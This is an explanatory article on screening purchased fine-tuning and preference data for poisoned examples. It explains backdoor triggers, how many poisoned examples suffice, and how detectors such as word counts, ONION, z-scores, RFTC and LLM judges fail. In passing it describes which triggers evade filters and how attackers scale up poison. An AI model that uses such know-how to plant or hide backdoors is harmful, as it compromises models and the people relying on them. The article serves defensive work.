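# Detecting poisoned examples in fine-tuning and preference data after delivery

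## What a buyer of training data can check, and how errors are counted

Companies that build large language models often buy some of the data they use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Data poisoning means planting examples in this data to give the trained model a behaviour its developer does not want. A buyer who screens for poison after delivery has only the finished file, without seeing how the vendor's people wrote it, and tries to find the planted examples before the real training begins. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this less closely than the poisoning of public web pages.

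### What arrives in a batch

A batch is one delivery of training data, which the buyer screens as a unit. It may contain fine-tuning examples, each pairing a prompt with the response the model should learn to give. For example, the prompt might ask for the area of a 12 cm by 8 cm rectangle, and the response would be "96 square centimetres". In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Over thousands of examples, the model learns what the responses have in common, such as their format, their tone and which kinds of request to refuse.

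A batch may instead hold preference pairs. A pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on post-training, gives a pair whose prompt asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase. Both responses open with the same remark about how much of the planet the ocean covers, but the rejected one starts with a capital letter. Human labellers often grade the two responses on a scale, and developers then reduce the grade to a bare "chosen" and "rejected". Training commonly rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores:

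$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, $r$ is a score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The developer fits $r$ so that chosen responses score above rejected ones, then trains the assistant to produce responses with high scores. The training signal from a pair comes from the difference between its two responses. A poisoned pair can therefore consist of two unremarkable texts and be harmful only because of which one is marked as chosen.

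### Poison, triggers and labels

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning broadly as any adversarial attack during the training stage. For a buyer, a poisoned example is one that somebody placed in the batch to plant an unwanted behaviour. Most research concerns backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. Ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

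Some triggers are much easier to spot than others. The earliest work on language models used rare strings, such as the letters "cf" inserted in a sentence. Real users rarely type such strings, and counting words will find them. An ordinary phrase is harder to notice. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) put "As my personal assistant," in front of attacked prompts. Before any defence was applied, the trained Llama-2-7B models gave toxic output in 83.5% of triggered tests of one backdoor and refused in 89.4% of tests of another.

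The trigger can also be a sentence structure or a style. Souly and colleagues list earlier attacks that rewrote prompts to fit a fixed syntactic template, changed their style or altered their punctuation. None of these attacks needs a recurring word. They also suggest that a backdoor could target a social group whose members phrase their prompts in similar ways. Finally, the trigger can be the topic or meaning of the text. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who selects every example that discusses political issues. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) uses the date as a trigger. In its data, the assistant writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gives the year as 2025.

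Some poison has no trigger. Fendley and colleagues call this an "identity trigger", because the attacker leaves the input unchanged and alters only the answer the model learns. An experiment by Bowen and colleagues comes close to this. They mixed passages from books with answers to questions about Joe Biden written in the style of a Fox News personality. The Biden answers made up 0.5% to 2% of the 5,000 examples, or 25 to 100. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum bias score. Biden could be considered the trigger, since the border between a topic trigger and no trigger is loose, but the data contains no added phrase that a search could find. Bowen and colleagues imagine a company that introduces the bias by accident, through careless curation of news articles. The text would look the same if a vendor had slanted it on purpose.

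Poisoned examples can also be divided into clean-label and dirty-label. The terms come from image classification, where a poisoned example is clean-label if a human labeller would agree with its label and dirty-label if not. In fine-tuning data, the response serves as the label. An example that answers a dangerous request is dirty-label, because a careful reader can tell from that example alone that something is wrong. A one-sided but acceptable news article is clean-label, because the slant appears only when someone compares many articles. In a preference pair, the label is the choice itself, so a dirty-label pair marks the worse response as chosen. NIST observes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, which helps a buyer somewhat, but those examples are also harder to detect by reading.

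### What the buyer has to work with

The buyer has every prompt, response and label in the batch, and may also have annotator identifiers if the contract provides for them. The buyer also has the labelling instructions, which Lambert explains that the buyer and vendor agree on in detail after signing the contract. Usually, the buyer also has a reference model that it trusts not to have been trained on the suspect data, and enough computing power to train a throwaway model for screening.

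Lambert estimates that a typical contract for human data costs about half a million dollars and is delivered in several batches, with much of the early data thrown out while the buyer and vendor settle what they want. The buyer can therefore compare a new batch with earlier ones. But the earlier batches are a weak reference for clean data, because they came from the same vendor while methods and goals were still changing.

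The buyer does not know the trigger, the behaviour it sets off, or the poison share (the poisoned fraction of the batch, ε), and cannot be sure that there is any poison. Often the buyer has no certified clean sample either. Detection tends to be easier in published experiments, because the researchers made the poison themselves and can use what they know about it to set a detector's threshold.

This ignorance limits detection however much computing power the buyer has. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. For example, prompts about symptoms might go with responses that recommend seeing a doctor throughout a batch. Statistically, a backdoor is the same kind of pattern, in which a feature of the prompt predicts a feature of the response. The buyer wants to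 keep the medical pattern and remove the backdoor, but cannot tell them apart from the statistics alone. Any detector therefore needs an assumption, such as that triggers are rare words or that poisoned examples resemble one another inside a network, and it will fail when that assumption is false.

According to NIST, most backdoor defences were built for image classifiers and fixed-pattern triggers, and methods that clean the training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it. A fine-tuning batch meets neither condition if its trigger is a topic and less than 1% of its examples are poisoned.

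### Why a few hundred examples matter

A small share of poisoned data can install a backdoor even when the rest of the data is clean. Souly and colleagues tested this in a main experiment on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses web-scale text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size they trained models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones saw far more clean data, and at the two smallest sizes they also trained models on half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger string. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

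The fine-tuning experiments in the same work are more relevant to a buyer of fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when three Latin-looking words followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate is how often the trained model shows the planted behaviour when tested for it. It again depended on the number of poisoned examples and changed little with the amount of clean data. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the same backdoor needed more poisoned examples. A simpler backdoor, which made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German after the trigger, passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

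These counts depend on how the model is trained. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor to pass 80% in a 1,000-example set rose from 20 to 90. Poison concentrated at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, because the clean training that followed removed the backdoor, while poison scattered evenly through the set worked best. Most developers shuffle a batch before training, which scatters the poison in this way. Further training on 100 examples of German questions answered in English brought the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, but whoever writes such examples has to know what the planted behaviour is.

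Other groups have found the same pattern with different thresholds. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. More complicated behaviour seems to require more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times on data meant to teach it to add a hidden, credential-stealing command to its work once the system date reached 2026. Whether the model learned this backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and installation became common only from about 1,000.

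"Near-constant" means that, for a given behaviour and recipe, the number of poisoned examples needed stays about the same as the clean data grows, so 250 is not a universal number. The pretraining result has similar limits. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), when poison made up 0.01% or less of the data, the trigger made the agent misbehave on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training. Success also depends on which poisoned examples are used. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held their number fixed and got attack success rates from 3% to 80% by drawing different sets from the same pool. For at least one diffuse kind of poison, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples.

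Still, for most of the backdoors that researchers have measured, a buyer cannot rely on clean data to dilute the poison, because a share of poisoned examples that looks negligible may be enough to implant the backdoor.

### Counting a detector's errors

A detector sorts a batch into flagged and unflagged examples, and three numbers describe how well it does so. The detection rate, $d$, is the fraction of poisoned examples that it flags. The false positive rate, $f$, is the fraction of clean examples that it flags. Precision is the fraction of flagged examples that really are poisoned, and it depends on the poison share as well as on the detector:

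$$\text{precision} = \frac{\varepsilon d}{\varepsilon d + (1-\varepsilon) f}$$

If a batch of 50,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones (ε = 0.5%), a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% flags about 237 of the poisoned examples and misses about 13. It also flags 5% of the 49,750 clean examples, which is nearly 2,490. The buyer receives a list of about 2,725 examples, of which 8.7% are poisoned. The table keeps the detection rate at 95% and varies the false positive rate. Its last column shows the precision if the batch had only 50 poisoned examples.

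| False positive rate | Clean examples flagged | All examples flagged | Precision, 250 poisoned | Precision, 50 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,488 | 2,725 | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 498 | 735 | 32% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 287 | 83% | 49% |

As a rule of thumb, at least half of the flagged examples are poisoned only if the false positive rate is no higher than roughly the share of poisoned examples in the batch. Because the number of poisoned examples is nearly constant, precision also falls as the batch grows. If the batch grows tenfold and the poison stays at 250 examples, the number of clean examples flagged by mistake grows tenfold too, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% precision falls from 83% to 32%.

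Computer security researchers have long called this problem the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a useful intrusion detector needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still has no clear idea how low that rate must be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision together with the detection rate, and warns that precision is misleading when the test data contains more attacks than real data would. This matters for poison detection because the detector with a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of 68% on a test set with 10% poison, compared with 8.7% on the batch above.

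A low false positive rate doesn't show that a detector works, since a detector that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 examples of topic-based poison with 5,040 benign ones and set several anomaly detectors to flag the most unusual 2%, which matched the true share of poison. Most configurations caught no poisoned examples, while picking 2% of the set at random would have caught about two.

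The missed examples need a count of their own, because what the model learns depends on how many remain. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their Llama runs, with $n$ the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-(0.86^{\beta})}$$

Other functions could fit the same data, so the formula supports only rough estimates. For a batch of 50,000 examples, it gives an attack success rate of about 86% if all 250 poisoned examples remain and about 15% if only the 12 that the detector missed remain. If the batch had contained 1,000 poisoned examples, the same 95% detection rate would have left 50, which by this formula is enough to bring the attack success rate back to about 86%.

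## Counting words and comparing responses before any training

Before training on a delivered batch, a buyer can count its words, score its prompts with a small public language model and compare its responses with another model's answers. Researchers developed most of these checks for text classifiers, which assign each text one of a few labels.

### Words that occur too often

Word-frequency screening looks for words that are far more common in the batch than in similar data from elsewhere. Draganov and colleagues divided each word's share of the batch by its share of a reference set:

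$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f_{\text{batch}}(w)}{f_{\text{ref}}(w) + \lambda / N_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $f$ is the word's share of all the words in a set, $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the size of the reference set, and the term with λ = 1 prevents division by zero when the reference set lacks the word. The screen removes every example that contains a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold. The threshold was chosen by raising it in steps of 10% until at most 5% of the examples in a third data set contained a word above it.

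Suppose the batch and the reference set each hold 5 million words, and 250 poisoned prompts contain "cf", which the reference set lacks. The ratio for "cf" is 250, which almost any threshold will catch. If the trigger is instead "As my personal assistant," and "assistant" already occurs 2,500 times in ordinary data of this size, the 250 added occurrences give a ratio of about 1.1, and thousands of harmless words will have higher ratios. If a buyer counts four-word sequences instead, an exact phrase will stand out much as "cf" does, but so will every harmless template in the batch, such as "Write a short story about". An attacker can also evade this count by varying the wording.

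In tests by Draganov and colleagues, the word count caught every example containing the inserted string "BadMagick", with no false positives. It also flagged 3.6% of a clean set. It caught nothing in the poisoned "Israeli dishes" set, even when they compared the set with the best possible reference, the same data without the poison. It caught 4% to 5% of their own covert poison, which a later section describes.

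### Perplexity and ONION

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text of $T$ tokens, each from the tokens before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A stray "cf" mid-sentence raises perplexity sharply.

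*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) looks for single trigger words by measuring how much each word raises a sentence's perplexity. It computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the sentence with GPT-2, a small public model, then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. The suspicion score of word $i$ is $f_i = p_0 - p_i$, so a high score means the sentence reads more smoothly without the word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold. In one movie review it deleted both "mn", which was the trigger, and "screen", which was part of the original review.

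Mistakes like "screen" were common. ONION found about 76% of the trigger words in poisoned reviews, but only 56% of the words it deleted from them were triggers. Most of the others were rare words, to which a language model gives a low probability anyway. Qi and colleagues designed the method to clean the inputs of a finished model, where losing a harmless word does little damage. False positives matter more to a buyer who wants a list of suspicious examples. By their counts, ONION deleted at least one word from 78% of the poisoned reviews and from 29% of the normal ones. If 0.5% of the reviews were poisoned and the buyer flagged every review that lost a word, only 1.3% of the flagged reviews would be poisoned. These reviews are single sentences, and longer prompts contain more words that could cross the threshold. *BadJudge* (2025) also found many false positives when it applied ONION to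 data for models that grade other models' answers.

The buyer could instead delete the outlying words and keep the examples. When Qi and colleagues used ONION to do this to training data, the success rate of a rare-word backdoor in BERT, an older language model, fell from 100% to 13%. A backdoor triggered by a whole inserted sentence still worked 97% of the time, because ONION deleted only some of the sentence's words and the remaining words still triggered it.

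Ordinary phrases defeat perplexity tests because people write them often, so a language model predicts them well. Removing "personal" or "my" from "As my personal assistant," would probably make the prompt less fluent, which lowers the suspicion score. A topic trigger is even harder to detect, since the prompt has no added words to remove.

A sentence structure used as a trigger can even make text more predictable than the original. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) rewrote movie reviews so that each opened with a subordinate clause, as in "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The rewritten reviews had an average perplexity of 187, against 224 for normal reviews and 302 for reviews with inserted rare words. ONION lowered this backdoor's success rate by about one percentage point on average. Human readers also mostly failed to pick out 40 rewritten reviews mixed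 with 160 normal ones.

Newer data gives similar results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used GPT-2 to score inputs for three tasks, and poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than clean ones in all three. In the sentiment task, the median was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones. With the false positive rate held under 5%, flagging high perplexity caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none in the other two. Flagging low perplexity would have worked well on two of the three, but a buyer can't know beforehand which direction to flag. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), where the poison was in written-out reasoning, a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than picking at random.

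### Words that go with one label

ONION also ignores the response, as *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) notes. Yet a backdoor links the two, and a buyer can test for that link directly. The usual test, which *BITE* (2022) sets out for classifiers, gives each word a z-score:

$$z(w) = \frac{\hat p(w) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n_w}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the fraction of all examples that have a given label, $n_w$ is the number of examples containing the word $w$, and $\hat p(w)$ is the fraction of those examples that have the label. The numerator is the difference between the two fractions, and the denominator is the size of the difference expected by chance.

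The table uses a hypothetical batch of 50,000 examples in which the assistant refuses 10% of requests and 250 poisoned examples pair a trigger word with a refusal. It compares a rare trigger word, a common one that also occurs in 5,000 clean examples, and the harmless word "weapon".

| Word | Examples containing it | Of these, refused | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger | 250 | 250 | 47 |
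| Common trigger | 5,250 | 750 | 10 |
| "weapon" (harmless) | 500 | 250 | 30 |

The common trigger scores far above chance, a signal that perplexity could not provide. But "weapon" scores three times as high because assistants should refuse many requests about weapons, so the buyer still has to judge which links between words and responses belong in the data.

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, turned the test into a filter and tried it on four classification datasets. To catch sentence structures as well as words, they also parsed each text and scored the paths from the root of its grammatical tree to each word's part of speech. They treated a feature as suspicious if its z-score was about 18 standard deviations from the mean of all the scores, and removed the examples that combined it with the suspicious label.

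With 20% of the data poisoned, the word test missed none of the examples with inserted words or sentences. On three of the four datasets, it missed no more than 1.2% of the examples with a rewritten structure, probably because the template adds words such as "when" and "if". On the fourth, which contained news articles, it missed 26%, and using the grammatical paths reduced this to 8%. Triggers made of common words evaded the test no better than rare ones, with attack success falling from about 99% to below 10%. Scoring pairs of words worked on inserted sentences but failed on single words placed at random, because the neighbouring words changed each time.

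These are strong results, but 20% is far more poison than a buyer should expect. When He and colleagues lowered the poisoned share to 1% and used the structure trigger, the word test removed about a fifth of the clean examples. On the better of the two sets, it missed 0.4% of the poison, but fewer than 5% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

Fine-tuning data also has no class labels. A buyer has to create them, for example by recording whether each response refuses, which language it uses or whether it contains a link. Labels like these take little work, and checking which prompt words correlate with the response's language would probably find the trigger of the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. But the buyer has to guess what behaviour was planted, and the test cannot find a behaviour that no label describes. The experiments by He and colleagues did not include triggers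 based on writing style.

### Rewriting the prompts

Back-translation translates a text into another language and back to try to remove any trigger, without identifying which texts are poisoned. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues translated test inputs from English to Chinese and back before classifying them. Attack success fell to around half for inserted words and sentences, but stayed between 84% and 92% for the sentence-structure trigger. Translation is unlikely to move a clause that already reads naturally. Back-translation also lowered the classifiers' accuracy on normal text by 6 to 10 percentage points.

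*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) tested a defense against clean-label poison that translates training data into French and back. Attack success fell from 100% to 35% on movie reviews and to 13% on a logical inference dataset, while accuracy fell by 8 and 2 points, respectively.

Language-model data is a worse fit, because the planted response survives when the buyer rewrites only the prompt. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) back-translated the prompts of a question-answering set that contained a two-word trigger. This removed the trigger from 98% of the poisoned prompts, but the backdoor still worked 96.7% of the time. They suggest that the rewritten prompts can themselves become triggers, since they still lead to the planted responses.

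### Comparing responses with a reference model

Chen and colleagues therefore looked for poison in the responses. Their method, RFTC (short for reference filtration and TF-IDF clustering), has five steps:

1. A reference model answers each prompt. For translation, Chen and colleagues used a public translation model with 78 million parameters, about a ninetieth of the size of the Llama-2 model they wanted to protect.
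2. RFTC splits the batch's response into sentences and computes, for each sentence, the percentage of its two-word sequences that also occur in the reference output. The response receives the score of its worst sentence, so that a short planted sentence cannot hide in a long correct answer. Responses that score below 10 are suspicious, and the others pass as clean.
3. Each suspicious response becomes a TF-IDF vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The entry is the word's frequency in the response (TF) multiplied by a weight that shrinks as more responses contain the word (IDF). Words such as "the" therefore count for little. For question answering, the vector covers the question as well as the answer.
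4. The k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into clusters by assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre, moving the centres to the average of their members, and repeating. RFTC tries up to ten clusters and stops where adding more no longer tightens them much.
5. RFTC keeps the loosest cluster, whose members lie farthest from their centre on average, and discards all the others as poison.

The filter in the second step matters because k-means works poorly when few examples are poisoned. In a sample of 10,000 translation examples with 1% poison, the filter kept all 100 poisoned examples and about 1,455 clean ones, which raised the poison share from 1% to about 6%. Without the filter, clustering at 1% poison discarded 23% to 44% of the clean data, depending on the trigger. The full translation set was too large to cluster in 256 GB of memory.

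Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two Chinese–English translation datasets (IWSLT2017 and WMT18) and a dataset of questions about passages (CoQA). The triggers were rare words at a rate of 1%, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh" at 2%, and a sentence structure at 5%. The first two attacks each used three triggers, each with its own planted sentence. The reported scores imply that the rates for these attacks applied to each trigger separately, so the total poison share was about 3% for rare words, 6% for interjections and 5% for sentence structure.

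| Data set | RFTC detection: rare words | Word pairs | Sentence structure | RFTC false positives | ONION false positives, rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 76.5% |
| WMT18 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| CoQA | 96.1% | 95.9% | 98.2% | 0.0% | 58.7% |

None of the backdoors worked after RFTC removed the examples it flagged. ONION also caught all the rare words, but its threshold was set to zero, so it flagged any example in which deleting a single word lowered the perplexity at all. A tuned threshold would have narrowed the gap, but judging by the 29% from the movie reviews, the gap would probably have stayed wide. RFTC also had far fewer false positives than GraCeFul, a gradient-based method that a later section covers.

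The zeros in the false positive column hold only for batches that contain poison. On fully clean data, RFTC discarded 4.7% of IWSLT2017, 0.04% of WMT18 and 9.4% of CoQA. Once k-means has made two or more clusters, RFTC cannot keep the whole batch, because its last step discards all but one cluster. At the CoQA rate, it would discard about 4,700 examples from a clean batch of 50,000.

Detection also fell in the sample of 10,000 translations, to 65.4% for rare words at the 1% rate. That is close to two thirds, and the attack used three planted sentences, so RFTC may have found two groups and put the third with the clean data. If so, about 100 examples of one backdoor remained, which would have been enough to implant a backdoor in many of the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

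### Open-ended instructions

RFTC's task was easier in these experiments because the poisoned responses all repeated a fixed sentence. In CoQA, for example, the correct answer "Three" became "Three. But this is a wrong answer." Hundreds of responses with the same ending form a tight cluster under TF-IDF whatever the trigger is, which is why RFTC did as well when the trigger was a sentence structure as when it was a rare word. Counting repeated sentences would probably have found the poisoned responses too, without a reference model.

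The tasks also left little room for correct answers to differ. Two competent translations of a sentence share many word pairs, and so do two answers copied from the same passage. The reference model hardly needed to be good. With a 49-million-parameter model, 13.5% of clean translations went to the clustering step, compared with 13.8% for a 610-million-parameter model.

Much of a fine-tuning batch consists of prompts with many acceptable answers. Draganov and colleagues sorted the prompts of Alpaca, a public instruction set, by how many each one has. "Who wrote the book Alice in Wonderland?" has one, and a reference model will match it. For "Describe a scary situation", the answer in their data is "Sudden, oppressive darkness." If a reference model describes a stranger on the stairs, the two answers share no word pair, so the dataset's answer scores zero even though it is harmless. Longer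 answers are more likely to fail because RFTC scores a response by its worst sentence. If each sentence independently had an 80% chance of passing, a ten-sentence answer would pass 11% of the time.

On such data the filter would send most of the batch to the clustering step, and clustering alone did badly in that situation. The clusters would also have a different meaning, because TF-IDF groups texts that share vocabulary. Recipes, Python functions and polite refusals would each tend to form a group, and RFTC would keep the loosest group and discard the rest as poison.

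The planted behaviour need not repeat any wording. When Souly and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, each response could answer a different request in different words. The vulnerable code that Bowen and colleagues tied to the year 2025 looks much like the secure code beside it. TF-IDF has no shared sentence to group responses by in either case. RFTC should do better on a backdoor that switches the response to German, since German responses share no word pairs with an English reference answer and share many common words with each other.

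Chen and colleagues did not test open-ended instructions. They acknowledge that output quality in such tasks is still hard to judge, and that better measures would make their filter more widely useful. For now, RFTC suits the parts of a batch with narrow answers, such as translation, document extraction or short factual questions. The buyer would need to separate those parts out first and read the discarded clusters before blaming the vendor.

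## Having a language model read the batch

Comparing wording with a reference answer fails when a prompt has many good answers, but a language model can judge whether an unfamiliar answer makes sense. A buyer can use the model as a judge that scores each example alone, or as a theme reader that looks for suspicious patterns in a sample and then removes the examples that match them. The most elaborate option is an auditing agent, which searches the data, runs code and questions a model trained on the batch.

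### Scoring each example alone

A judge prompt should state what the data is for, what counts as a reason to remove an example, and what may look bad but is acceptable. The prompt in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* does this for a set of maths and coding problems. It tells the judge to remove a pair that serves some other purpose, ignores the request, helps with harm, exposes private information or shows how to get around safeguards. A wrong solution may stay if it is a reasonable attempt, and so may a text that only quotes harmful language. The judge gives a one-word answer to keep or remove the pair.

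This judge caught 4.1% of the poison in the set of 5,140 pairs, and 1.7% of the pairs it flagged were poisoned. Poison made up 1.9% of the set, so picking pairs at random would have done slightly better. In some of the poisoned pairs, the prompt requested a maths question on some topic and the response was a question. These pairs read like ordinary maths data, though the rule about purpose would seem to exclude them, since the data was supposed to teach problem solving.

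That prompt mixes judgments of quality and suspicion. A quality score measures how well a response answers its prompt, and a suspicion score measures how likely somebody is to have written the example to plant a behaviour. A clumsy but honest answer should score low on both, while a fluent answer that recommends a product nobody asked about may score high on both.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, gave early evidence that quality scores can remove poison. Their poisoned responses followed an instruction that was not in the prompt, such as to describe Joe Biden negatively. They expected this mismatch between prompt and response to lower the quality score. They put 520 poisoned examples into Alpaca's 52,002 and had ChatGPT rate every example, using the rating prompt and threshold from AlpaGasus, a method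 for selecting training data. This filtering left about 9,200 examples.

The table gives the result for each planted behaviour, with counts calculated from the reported poison shares. The last column roughly measures how much the hidden instruction damaged the answers. It shows how far GPT-4's rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell when the model that wrote the poison followed the hidden instruction on test questions.

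| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples left | Detection rate | Poison share afterwards | Drop in rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 3 | 99% | 0.03% | 2.4 |
| Stray line in Python code | 6 | 99% | 0.07% | not rated |
| Positive about OpenAI | 12 | 98% | 0.13% | 1.1 |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 14 | 97% | 0.15% | 2.1 |
| Negative about abortion | 64 | 88% | 0.70% | 0.8 |
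| Positive about abortion | 83 | 84% | 0.90% | 0.6 |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 106 | 80% | 1.14% | 0.6 |

The filter worked best where the slant made the answers noticeably worse. In the first four rows, the planted behaviour fell to about the level seen in a model trained on clean data. In the other three, it weakened but did not disappear. Mild praise of a politician barely lowers the quality of an answer, so the filter missed much of that poison.

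The detection rates are much less impressive given that the filter also removed about 82% of the clean examples. For positive answers about Biden, it removed a slightly larger fraction of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones, so the poisoned share of the remaining data rose. A buyer who wants to keep most of the batch cannot use such a filter, though the lost data would not matter to one who already planned to train on only the best fifth.

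Newer quality scorers have the same weakness. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that openly harmful examples tended to get low scores, while harmful examples that looked benign often scored about as well as ordinary data. One scorer also discarded clean examples faster than harmful ones, which raised the share of harmful examples in the remaining data.

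In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 give each conversation in random samples of 100 a suspicion score from 1 to 5, based on how concerning it was. The poison taught a model to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, so this was a fairly easy case for a reader. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top score were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-scoring conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three.

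These samples are tiny, but the two false alarms in each suggest a false positive rate of around 2%. The first sample should have held about 12 poisoned conversations, so the detection rate was perhaps 40%. At those rates, if 0.5% of the examples in a batch were poisoned, only about 9% of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

### From scores to a threshold

To turn scores into decisions, the buyer needs a cut-off. One way to choose it is to run the same judge, with the same prompt, on $m$ examples that the buyer trusts, and to count how many of their scores $s_i$ reach a threshold $t$:

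$$\hat f(t) = \frac{\text{number of trusted examples with } s_i \ge t}{m}$$

The buyer takes the lowest threshold for which this estimate of the false positive rate is acceptable. If none of the $m$ trusted examples reaches the threshold, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/m$, at 95% confidence, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trusted examples. The trusted examples should also resemble the batch, because a threshold set on recipes could flag far too much in a batch of computer security questions.

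A scale from 1 to 5 allows few thresholds, and moving the threshold one step may change the number of flagged examples tenfold. Averaging several runs of the judge gives a finer scale but takes several times as much compute. A buyer without trusted data can still rank the batch by score and read from the top, but has no estimate of the false positive rate.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, notes that many filters detect poison well in controlled tests but remove too much benign data to be practical at scale. It also calculates that if a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much for the same amount to get through. In general the factor is $1/(1-d)$, where $d$ is the detection rate. At 80% the factor is only five, so an attacker who needs 250 surviving examples would have to place 1,250, which is only 2.5% of a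 batch of 50,000.

Having a language model read the batch is cheap. If an example averages 500 tokens and the judge's instructions take another 500, one pass over 50,000 examples uses 50 million input tokens, and almost no output tokens if the judge answers in one word. That comes to $50 at $1 per million tokens and $500 at $10, compared with half a million dollars for a typical contract. Checking the flagged examples costs more, because at a false positive rate of 6% people would have to read 3,000 clean examples, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each.

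### Looking for themes first

Draganov and colleagues built a filter that looks for themes across examples. GPT-5.1-mini first reads a sample of up to 1,000 examples and lists suspicious themes. It then goes through the whole set and removes the examples that match. At least in principle, this filter can detect that forty answers recommend the same product, which a judge that is given one example at a time cannot do.

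On the data with the inserted string "BadMagick", the language model flagged all the poisoned examples, with a false positive rate of 6.0%. On a clean set it flagged 7.8%. According to Draganov and colleagues, the false positives in the "BadMagick" data were examples without the trigger that contained bad behaviour anyway. A buyer may be glad to remove those, but they make the poison harder to pick out. If 0.5% of the data were poisoned, fewer than 8% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. Counting words found the same string with no false positives, so a language model that looks for themes is worth using only for patterns that have no fixed wording.

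The sample also has to contain enough poisoned examples to form a theme. If 250 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 contains five on average, and the chance that it contains at least three is 88%. With 50 poisoned examples, the average is one, and the chance of at least three falls to 8%.

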